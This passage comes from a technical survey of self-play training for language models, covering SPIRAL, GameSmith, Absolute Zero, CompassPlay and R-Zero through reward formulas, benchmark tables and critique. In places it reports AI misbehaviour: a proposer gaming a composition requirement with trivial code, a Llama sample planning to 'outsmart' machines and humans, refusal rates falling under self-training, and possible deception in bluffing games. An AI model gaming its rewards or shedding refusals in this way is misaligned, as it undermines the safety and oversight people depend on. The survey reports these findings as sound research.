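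They attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The reward probably contributed too, because a good move earns the same reward with or without reasoning. In a game as small as Kuhn poker, a model can play reasonably well without writing out its reasoning, so it loses no reward when it stops, even though it needs that reasoning for mathematics.

#### Fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. It worked better against two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, but the gains levelled off and stayed below those from self-play.

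Against Gemini, the model won no games at step 16, 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384. In self-play, it won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model learned to exploit a fixed strategy. The rise could equally reflect ordinary improvement, and a model that cycled between strategies without improving could also win about 50 percent of its self-play games. The benchmark scores are better evidence that self-play helped more than playing against Gemini.

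#### Transfer to mathematics

The next table gives the average of the published scores on the study's six mathematics tests. The imitation column shows results for models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 25,000 winning game records from Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | SPIRAL | Gain from SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | +10.5 |
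| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.1 | 44.8 | 48.5 | +11.4 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.6 | 25.3 | 31.3 | +5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.6 | 20.2 | 20.7 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.0 | 61.1 | 64.4 | +1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they gained 6 to 11 points. The last two had already had further training and gained about 2 points or less. This suggests that base models benefit partly by learning to do what instruction-tuned models already do, such as reasoning before they answer and putting the answer where a program can find it.

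The game results support this. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games, fewer than a player choosing moves at random. In Pig Dice, which was not one of the three training games, it won 0.2 percent. After training on any one of those three, it won more than 97 percent of its Pig Dice games. An instruction-tuned model with no game training did about as well, so the improvement probably doesn't come from a deep understanding of the game. Across six games, the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6 percent and the model trained on all three games averaged 59.5 percent.

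Liu and colleagues offer a more ambitious explanation, that games teach patterns of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to label 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, analysis by cases appeared in 72 percent of the game records and 71 percent of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 percent of the records but only 28 percent of the solutions, as expected, since few mathematics problems call for them. These habits may well help with mathematics, but the labels don't show that the model learned them from games, because training directly on mathematics might have made them more common too.

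Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over all eight benchmarks from 34.0 to 43.4. Adding the other two games raised it only to 44.5. If each game taught a separate skill that mattered for the benchmarks, adding them would probably have raised the average more.

### GameSmith

Three games are a small sample, and writing more by hand takes time. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write new ones. It starts with three templates based on the SPIRAL games, one for placing pieces on a grid, one for betting and one for trading. Each template contains code that the models cannot change, which handles rewards, hidden information and the text that players see. A designer model writes the rules of a new game, and an engineer model fills in a few functions, such as those that determine which moves are legal and who has won.

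In one new grid game, both players place the same mark and whoever completes a line loses. In one betting game, the winner is the player whose card ranks have the higher bitwise XOR, an operation on binary numbers. The models proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection, making 29 families with the three originals. The system then varied the rules, board sizes and notation to produce 336 variants.

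#### Checking that the rules are right

Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game, so GameSmith tests each game in several ways. It replays identical moves in two versions of a game to check, for example, that changing the symbols on the board doesn't change the winner. Other tests check that the game ends, that rewards add up to zero and that neither player can see the other's hidden cards.

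Li and colleagues planted 30 bugs in the original games to check the tests, which found all 30. The most instructive bug gave the win to the wrong player, so a model trained on that version would have learned to lose. The rewards still added up to zero, the games still ended and the variants still agreed with one another, so every replay test passed. Only a comparison with a second version of the game, which a different language model had written from the same rules, caught the bug.

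This check can miss errors if both models misread the rules in the same way. When the researchers compared ten of the accepted games with their written rules, eight matched exactly. One of the other two rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

#### Training on many games

GameSmith first has Qwen3-32B play the games against itself, then fine-tunes a smaller model on the records (distillation). The smaller model next continues training through self-play. RAE works poorly in this second stage because it keeps a separate average for every variant and role, and with hundreds of variants, most averages come from only a few games.

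The replacement, called CRAB, combines two estimates of the expected result. One is the average ȳ of the other recent games of the same kind, and the other is a prediction m based on the game's rules, its size and the player's role:

b = (Kȳ + κm) / (K + κ)

K is the number of other games in the average, and κ sets the weight of the prediction. When K and κ are both 4, as is typical in the main experiments, the average and the prediction count equally. If the other four games average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win has an advantage of 0.7, before adjusting for the strength of each position. In a test with a frozen model, this baseline had a squared error of 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the recent average alone and 0.129 for the prediction alone.

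The table shows the average score on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. All columns after the first use GameSmith's games.

| Model | Before | Distillation | Then self-play with RAE | Then self-play with CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
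| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model. Self-play with CRAB added 0.3 to 2.8 points, while two of the four models got slightly worse with RAE. RAE's scores also peaked early, usually within 40 steps, then fell well below their starting point and stayed there for most of the run.

#### Do more games help?

Li and colleagues kept the number of game records for Qwen3-4B-Base fixed and varied how many families the records came from. The average score rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23, with the biggest increase between 4 and 8. They repeated this with three random selections of families, so the result doesn't depend on one selection. Adding more records from the same 29 families helped only up to about 1,000 records, after which the score stayed near 62.

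More kinds of games brought more transfer, at least up to a point. But the experiment measured distillation from Qwen3-32B into only one small model, so it doesn't show whether a model that learns mainly from its own play would keep improving as the number of games grows.

The new games helped most where they contained something the old ones lacked. Compared with distillation from the three SPIRAL games, they raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 6.1 points but slightly lowered its logic and spatial reasoning scores. Li and colleagues point to the arithmetic in many of the new betting and trading games, such as adding up card ranks or calculating bonuses. Learning mathematics from such games is less surprising than learning it from tic-tac-toe.

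### How much of the gain comes from the games?

A model's benchmark score can rise after game training for reasons unrelated to games. The model may have learned to present its answers properly, or benefited from more training, which any reasonable material could have provided.

GameSmith has the most useful controls. For one of them, Li and colleagues kept the prompts and the required answer format but deleted the reasoning from the game records. In another, the same teacher solved ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics, with the same amount of text. A third used only the three SPIRAL games. These are the average scores after distillation:

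| Model | Before | Format only | Non-game problems | SPIRAL games | GameSmith games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

Format alone isn't enough, since every model in that column did much worse than before. However, these models also learned to answer without reasoning, which would hurt their scores whatever the format. The control shows that putting an answer in the right place doesn't explain the gain, but a base model may still mainly need examples of somebody reasoning at length about any subject.

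The column for non-game problems is a check on that possibility. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 15.3 points from non-game problems and 17.0 from games, a difference of 1.7 points. Games were better by 3.1 points for the larger Qwen model and 3.3 for GLM, but worse by 5.8 for Mistral. So most of the Qwen models' gain isn't specific to games.

Still, the games did impressively well. The ordinary problems, 43 percent of which were competition mathematics, came from eight datasets with known answers, and the researchers removed any solution with a wrong answer. The games contained no mathematics problems, yet they led to higher mathematics scores for both Qwen models and GLM. This suggests that games are a good substitute for annotated problems, at least for some models.

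The self-play stage has no equivalent control. Li and colleagues say that annotated data has no further use there, but problems with known answers could have supplied rewards for ordinary RLVR. Running RLVR from the same distilled model, with the same amount of compute, would show whether playing games at this stage is better than solving problems.

SPIRAL lacks this comparison too, so we don't know how a base model would have done with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its results do support self-play as a way to train on games. Imitating expert games in the right format doesn't account for the whole gain, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play, even with the same games and output format. The best evidence for an additional benefit comes from DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model. Imitating expert games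 made it worse, while SPIRAL raised its mathematics average by 1.4 points. This gain is small, but it is unlikely to come from correcting poor formatting.

### Why correct rules don't guarantee useful play

The rules of a game are a reliable verifier because the players can't influence them. A program counts the marks on a board or compares two lists of items, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result. If a majority vote among the solver's answers were the verifier instead, a shared mistake could earn a reward. In tic-tac-toe, two copies of a model may both mistake a losing position for a winning one, but one of them will still lose.

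However, the program checks only the result, not how the players reached it. A strategy needs to work only against the opponents in training, and in self-play those opponents share the player's habits. The inverted proposals in Deal or No Deal were valid under the rules, and they worked as long as both players made the same mistake. SPIRAL's bare moves were also legal.

In cooperative games, self-play can also encourage private conventions, because players gain from anything that helps them coordinate. Liao and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which models trained through self-play drifted away from language that people could understand. Their own models stayed readable, perhaps because they trained for only ten rounds, but became specialised to playing with copies of themselves. In cooperative games between copies, 89.6 percent ended in a deal that neither player could improve without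 making the other worse off, compared with 38 percent of games with human partners. The model's messages had grown much longer, and some people didn't read them to the end. In the semi-competitive game, the messages became shorter and the vocabulary smaller.

A zero-sum game removes the incentive to cooperate on a private code, but it doesn't reward clear language or varied play. A player may also win by bluffing, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied whether their models learned to cheat or deceive. Their training did discourage large changes, by penalizing movement away from the previous model and adding instruction data. SPIRAL set its corresponding penalty to zero. Only the model's earlier training encouraged it to write readable reasoning, or any reasoning, because SPIRAL's objective didn't require it.

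## Absolute Zero: inventing coding problems and checking them by running the code

The rules of a game determine who has won, but they also limit practice to that game. Absolute Zero checks answers just as reliably by running code, and it lets the model choose what to practise by writing short Python programs and answering questions about them. Zhao and colleagues released the system, called the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. They describe it as using "zero data" because nobody supplied problems, answers or worked solutions for this stage of training. However, the model had already learned from a vast amount of text and code, and humans wrote the instructions for both writing and solving the problems.

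### Three kinds of problem from one program

Every problem comes from a triplet (p, i, o), where p is a program, i is an input and o is the output that p returns for i. The kind of problem depends on which part the solver has to supply:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it.
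- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short message, and writes the program.

Suppose p returns the sum of the two smallest numbers in a list. For the input [5, 1, 3] the output is 4, so 4 is the answer to the deduction problem. In the abduction problem, the verifier accepts [2, 2] as well as the original list, because it runs p on the solver's answer and checks only that the output is 4.

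Induction needs more than one example, since many programs turn [5, 1, 3] into 4. In one published case, the proposer wrote ten inputs and the solver saw five. The solver's program also had to return the right outputs for the other five, so it couldn't succeed by listing the answers it had seen. The proposer's message narrows down the programs that would fit.

### How a problem enters training

AZR stores earlier problems in three buffers, one for each kind of problem. Before training, Zhao and colleagues filled the buffers by giving the model a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged, and having the model write more. Training began once each buffer held four batches of 64 problems. The researchers say the model could have started without the example.

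For a new deduction or abduction problem, the proposer sees six triplets drawn at random from the buffer and writes a program and an input. For an induction problem, it sees one earlier program and writes new inputs and the message. The gate then applies three checks:

1. The program must run without an error and return something.
2. It must not use any module on a list of forbidden ones, such as those that control other processes or generate random numbers.
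3. It must return the same output when the system runs it twice.

The last check matters because the recorded output is the answer key. Running a program twice can't prove that it is deterministic, since a program that chose between two outputs at random would pass half the time. The ban on random numbers removes the most obvious nondeterministic programs.

These checks show that a problem has a correct answer, but not that solving it teaches anything. In one published abduction problem, any list of 20 items produces the required output, because the program uses only the list's length and never reads its items. The program still has nested loops and a zigzag path through a matrix, and the proposer described the task as rebuilding that matrix from a jumbled list.

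AZR adds every valid problem to the buffer, whether or not the proposer earned a reward for it. If a batch has too few valid new problems, AZR fills it with old ones. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which applies a similar loop to optimization problems, is stricter. It keeps only the problems that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails, removes duplicates, and trains on four new problems for every old one. Researchers have since removed AZR's validity check to find out how much the loop depends on it.

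### What the proposer earns

The solver makes eight attempts at each proposed problem. If s is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The reward is 0.875 for a problem the solver gets right once in eight attempts, 0.5 for four successes and 0.125 for seven. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as highest for problems of moderate difficulty.

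The proposer can't choose how many attempts succeed, though. A very hard problem usually defeats all eight and pays nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the average reward is 1 − q − (1 − q)⁸:

| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance that all eight fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.29 |
| 0.125 | 34% | 0.53 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.65 |
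| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.875 | almost 0 | 0.125 |

On average, then, the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts instead of eight, this optimum would fall to about 6 percent, because the solver would be much less likely to fail every attempt at a very hard problem. Using more attempts to estimate the pass rate more accurately would therefore push the proposer toward harder problems.

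The reward also doesn't account for why the solver fails, so an instructive problem and a merely tedious one get the same reward if their pass rates are equal. Proposers in long theorem-proving runs have learned to exploit rewards of this kind.

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For both roles, a response that is wrong but correctly formatted scores −0.5, and one with a formatting error scores −1. A proposed problem that fails the gate counts as a formatting error, so the reward strongly favors proposing code that runs.

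### Six baselines

Although the solver makes eight attempts to estimate each pass rate, its own training uses only one attempt per problem. GRPO would have no group of attempts to compare, so AZR compares each response with responses to other problems. It sorts them by role and by kind of problem, which gives six groups, and calculates the advantage within each group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

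Suppose the solver answers 70 percent of deduction problems correctly but only 20 percent of induction problems, and always uses the right format. A correct deduction answer has an advantage of +0.65, and a correct induction answer has an advantage of +2.00. If the two problem types were equally common and shared a baseline, both advantages would be +1.11, and training would favor deduction answers partly because deduction is easier. SPIRAL solves the same problem by keeping separate averages for the first and second player.

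When the solver attempts a problem it cannot solve, AZR gives the failed answer a negative advantage as long as the solver succeeded on another problem of the same kind. Training then makes that answer less likely without providing a better one. In GRPO, a problem that the solver fails on every attempt has no effect on the solver.

### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. The averages for Qwen2.5-14B below are calculated from its published scores on the individual benchmarks.

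| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | +8.0 |
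| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | +13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | +3.2 |

All six models improved, and all six gained more in mathematics than in coding (Llama only slightly more), even though every training problem was about code. Some of the tests are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each model answered each one once, so the 7-billion-parameter coder model's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 percent was a rise from two correct answers to six.

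#### Comparison with human-written problems

The paper's main claim is that AZR's 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4, beating every comparable model trained on human-written problems. The best of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. AZR scored 46.8 and SimpleRL-Zoo scored 46.3 when they started from that same model. Although AZR never trained on a mathematics problem, its invented problems worked about as well as SimpleRL-Zoo's 8,500 human-written mathematics problems and slightly worse than Open-Reasoner-Zero's 57,000 problems.

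The claim about transfer from coding to mathematics also calls for caution. Zhao and colleagues report that six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, while the two 7-billion-parameter AZR models gained 10.9 and 15.2. Four of the six started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, which left less room for improvement. The other two started from the same coder model as the AZR model that gained 15.2 points. They gained about 4 points, so AZR's advantage over them is still large, at about 11 points.

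#### What the larger gains mean

Among the coder models, the gain increases with size, from 5.7 to 10.2 to 13.2 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign for scaling. The trend is much weaker in the ordinary Qwen models, which gain 7.0 and 8.0 points.

Much of the 14-billion-parameter coder model's gain probably came from learning to reason before answering and to present its answers properly, as with SPIRAL's base models. It initially scored 10.7 on Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, while its 3-billion-parameter relative scored 18.4. The larger model is unlikely to have known less mathematics. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as AZR scored when trained from the ordinary base model.

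Llama started much lower and gained little. The same model reached 20.5 when trained on human-written mathematics problems with the SimpleRL method, compared with 19.2 with AZR. A weak model may write less useful problems as well as solve fewer of them, but this single comparison can't separate the two causes.

Coding results were also mixed. On HumanEval+, which tests whether a model can write a function that matches a written description, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.2 to 71.3 and the 14-billion-parameter one's from 78.0 to 70.7. The coder models' scores rose on the same test. Two of AZR's three kinds of problem involve reading a program rather than writing one, so the ordinary models may have had too little general coding practice.

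### Does the proposer need training?

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction problems | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no earlier problems | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
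| Only the solver is trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Surprisingly, training only the solver achieves 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. The learnability reward, which is meant to make the proposer teach the solver, adds only 1.4. Showing the proposer earlier problems matters more than this reward, perhaps because different examples lead to more varied programs. In the solver-only version, the two roles still share one network, so the proposer changes as the solver learns, but it isn't rewarded for finding problems of the right difficulty.

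Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other during training. It is also possible that an ordinary language model already writes enough problems of suitable difficulty when asked for varied and challenging programs.

#### A rerun from 2026

*CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a competing reward, reran AZR as a baseline on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps. It used three random seeds and averaged the scores over the last quarter of training, which makes the results less sensitive to luck than scores from a single checkpoint. The solver-only version was run once.

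| Version | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Only the solver is trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| AZR's proposer reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's proposer reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

AZR's proposer reward added almost two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. This is consistent with the original ablation, in which most of the gain came from training the solver, though one solver-only run isn't enough to determine the exact difference.

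The rerun also produced a much smaller gain in mathematics than the original. The two studies share several tests and report similar starting scores:

| Test | Original, before and after | Rerun, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0 → 72.6 | 53.4 → 60.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 → 57.5 | 45.0 → 43.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 → 38.2 | 19.3 → 30.4 |

The original settings allowed up to 500 steps, so longer training may explain part of the gap. Averaging over many checkpoints also gives a lower score than choosing a good one, and small differences in prompts or in how answers are extracted can affect the score too. Still, repeating the experiment at this length should produce a smaller improvement than the published 15 points.

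#### Rewarding useful problems instead of hard ones

CompassPlay's own reward starts from the observation that two problems with the same pass rate can differ greatly in what they teach. For each problem that the solver sometimes solves, the method calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on a correct solution would move the model's parameters. It does the same for 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

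r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

A value near 1 means that a small training step on the new problem should also help with the reference problems. A value of 0 means that, to a first approximation, the step wouldn't affect them.

This reward beat AZR's by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, but 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for AZR's. When compared at equal GPU time, the two rewards performed about equally up to roughly 60 GPU-hours, and the advantage appeared later. The mathematics scores varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points for CompassPlay, so the size of the benefit is uncertain with only three runs.

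The method needs human-written problems with solutions, though only 32 of them, so it does not meet the "zero data" condition. But it gives the proposer a target outside the loop, whereas AZR's reward measures only how hard a problem is for the current solver.

### Changes that didn't help

Zhao and colleagues list several variants that failed or didn't help. In one, they tried to make the problems harder by requiring the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, so that a new program f would process the result of an earlier program g. The proposer often wrote an f that just returned g(x), which met the requirement but made the problem no harder than the old one. The researchers considered checking for such shortcuts automatically but left that for future work.

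Absolute Zero also reports that drawing the proposer's examples from recent problems, rather than uniformly from the whole buffer, led to what the paper calls potential collapse. It gives no further details, but a plausible explanation is that the proposer imitates the recent problems it is shown, and its new problems then become the next examples. Uniform sampling continues to include early problems among the examples.

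When the buffers started with human-written LeetCode problems instead of the model's own, coding performance was higher early in training but levelled off at about the same point. Mathematics scores were lower.

Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference. One version rewarded programs that were more edits away from the examples in the prompt, and another rewarded unusual inputs and outputs. Complexity and variety already increased during ordinary AZR training, so the extra rewards may have had little to add. These measures are also easy to satisfy superficially, as the matrix program that ignored its list shows.

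Two attempts to remove hints from the problems lowered performance. In one, the researchers deleted comments from the programs, because some explained what the code did. In the other, they removed global variables that sometimes revealed the answer. They think comments help the solver with problems it otherwise couldn't solve, and that it can still learn by reasoning toward an answer it has already seen. The final system keeps both comments and global variables after the initial stage. Some of the solver's rewards therefore come from problems that contain their own answers, and the verifier can't distinguish these from the rest.

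### An alarming sample and tests of safety

At step 132 of the Llama run, the model wrote a plan for a "ludicrous and convoluted" function, with the stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several worrying outputs from this model.

The printed sample is weak evidence of a dangerous change. The model was acting as proposer and had been instructed to write a program that would challenge a test subject, in what the instructions described as an I.Q. test. A plan to outsmart the reader is an exaggerated version of that request. The paper also does not report how often such text appeared, or whether the same model would have produced it before training.

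In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the released 7- and 14-billion-parameter AZR models on standard sets of harmful requests. All of them gave safe responses less often than their starting models. In new training runs with the two 7-billion-parameter models, safety on one of these sets declined gradually over 200 steps. The starting models had not been through instruction tuning, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so these results are weak evidence about finished assistants.

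*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) ran 500 steps of AZR and of another self-training method on instruction-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Refusal rates on 520 harmful requests fell from 96 to 99 percent at the start to around 70 to 75 percent at the end, with much of the fall in the first 200 steps. The researchers use this result to motivate their own remedy, which limits how much training can change the parts of a model that they identify with refusal.

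AZR rewards correct answers about code and has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective preserves the model's tendency to refuse. Refusals can therefore decline without the model developing hostile aims. Other training that omits examples of refusal could have a similar effect.

### New ability or better use of existing ability?

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) uses pass@k to test whether AZR learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable. It compares AZR with its starting models at 3 and 7 billion parameters on tests including HumanEval+, MBPP+ (another coding test) and AIME.

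If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5 to 50 percent, pass@1 increases tenfold, but pass@64 barely changes because it was already 96 percent. Pass@64 would rise if the model learned to solve a problem that had been out of reach.

AZR did better at small k, but the starting model overtook it at large k. The difference at large k wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play destroyed any ability. Chae and colleagues conclude that training mainly concentrated probability on answers the model could already produce. DeepSeekMath tentatively reached much the same conclusion about reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

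Pass@k can overstate a model's ability on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, because a model that guesses widely will sometimes be right by luck when it has many attempts. The coding tests are less vulnerable to lucky guesses because a program has to pass several checks. Reliability also matters in practice, since a user who asks only once benefits greatly if the chance of a correct answer rises from 5 to 50 percent, whether or not the ability is new.

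#### Harder problems and less varied answers

Chae and colleagues also tested whether the proposer's problems became harder. They took 800 deduction problems from different stages of training and had both the trained and the untrained 7-billion-parameter model attempt each one eight times. Later problems had lower pass rates and drew longer responses. The trained model adjusted its answer length more than the untrained one, writing less for easy problems and more for hard ones.

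So the curriculum did get harder, as the reward was designed to make it. The paper concludes from this that the proposer is the critical component for improvement. That's hard to accept, because most of the gain appears when only the solver is trained, and rising difficulty alone doesn't show that harder problems caused the improvement.

Training the proposer may even make entropy collapse faster. Entropy collapsed in all the runs, but more slowly when a 3-billion-parameter model trained only as a solver. Chae and colleagues attribute this to the extra updates the shared network receives when both roles train. The proposer's outputs remained more varied than the solver's throughout. Since the comparison covers just one model size, it can't show whether the slower decline would allow longer training.

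The researchers then replaced AZR's proposer reward with one that peaks at a pass rate of one half:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − 2|s − 0.5| otherwise

A problem solved in four of eight attempts now earns a reward of 1, and one solved in one or seven attempts earns 0.25. Final validation accuracy was 2 percent lower with this change, and entropy behaved much as before. In theory the change should help the solver, because a mixture of successes and failures provides more to compare. AZR may benefit less than a GRPO-based system because its solver trains on one attempt per problem and so has no other attempts to compare it with.

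#### Is the starting model a ceiling?

Chae and colleagues add a formal argument that AZR can't exceed the limits of its starting model, because it trains only on answers that the model itself produces. They represent each update as multiplying an answer's probability by a weight and then rescaling, so an answer that starts at zero remains at zero. If every correct answer to a problem starts at zero, the model will never solve it. Letting the proposer choose the problems doesn't help, because the argument applies to any problem it might choose.

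The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but language models don't satisfy them exactly, because they normally give every possible sequence of words a probability above zero. A second version of the argument covers answers with negligible probability and limits how much their total probability can grow in one update. Even a small limit allows large changes over many updates. For example, growth of 1 percent per update multiplies a probability by about 145 over 500 updates.

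The formula also assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. But in a neural network, learning from one answer changes the probability of many others, including some the model has never produced. Practice on short programs could therefore make the right method for a longer program more likely, even if the model had no realistic chance of finding it at the start. The pass@k results show no sign of this happening to a significant extent in models with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

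In practice, the solver still has to find a correct answer before training can reinforce it. If a problem's success rate is one in a million, eight attempts will almost certainly all fail. The proposer then gets no reward for the problem, and the solver learns only to avoid the wrong answers it gave. Chae and colleagues suggest that overcoming this limit would take explicit exploration, training data from another source, or a different model or set of tools.

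## R-Zero: inventing questions and grading them by majority vote

Absolute Zero can use a problem only if a computer can run it and record the answer. A mathematics question written in words usually comes with no program to run, so a proposer that writes these questions needs a different verifier. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver itself. The solver answers each invented question ten times, and training treats its most frequent answer, called the majority-vote label, as correct. The researchers, most of them at a Tencent laboratory in Seattle, released the system in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

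### One iteration

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model, whereas the two roles in Absolute Zero share one network. One copy is the proposer and the other is the solver, and they take turns training:

1. With the solver frozen, GRPO trains the proposer to write mathematics questions that divide the solver's answers.
2. The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
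3. The gate keeps the questions with a middling level of agreement and attaches the majority-vote labels.
4. GRPO trains the solver on these questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The proposer's main reward depends on p̂, the share of the ten answers that match the most frequent one:

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

| Answers that match the most frequent one | Proposer's reward | Passes the gate? |
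|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.2 | no |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 9 of 10 | 0.2 | no |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | no |

Absolute Zero tried a reward of the same shape, but based it on the share of correct answers, while R-Zero's reward depends only on how much the solver's answers agree. Suppose a question has two possible readings, and the solver answers 12 in half of its attempts and 15 in the other half. The proposer earns the maximum reward for this question, although the question is difficult only because it is badly worded.

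Huang and colleagues justify the formula with a lower bound on how much the solver can still learn. The distance between the solver's current policy and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the chance of earning the reward and β is a constant. This bound is largest at p = ½. But it applies to whatever reward the solver receives, so when a vote decides the reward, the bound measures how much the solver could still learn about matching the label chosen by the vote.

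A second term in the proposer's reward discourages repetition. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in it. If 20 of 100 questions are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.2. The comparison covers only one batch, so repeating a question from an earlier iteration carries no penalty.

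The gate accepts questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues say this removes questions that are too easy or too hard, as well as many ambiguous or faulty ones, which tend to produce scattered answers. The question with two readings would still pass.

### Gains by iteration and model size

Huang and colleagues tested four base models on seven mathematics benchmarks. The OctoThinker models are based on Meta's Llama. The column for an untrained proposer gives results for a solver trained on questions from a proposer that had received no reinforcement learning.

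| Model | Start | Untrained proposer | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | +6.49 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 | +5.51 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 | +2.68 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 | +2.11 |

Every model improved in every iteration, but each of the two Qwen models made more than three-quarters of its gain in the first. Their starting averages are uncertain. The individual starting scores in the paper average 39.5 for the smaller model and 48.4 for the larger, which would make the gains 9.6 and 6.3 points.

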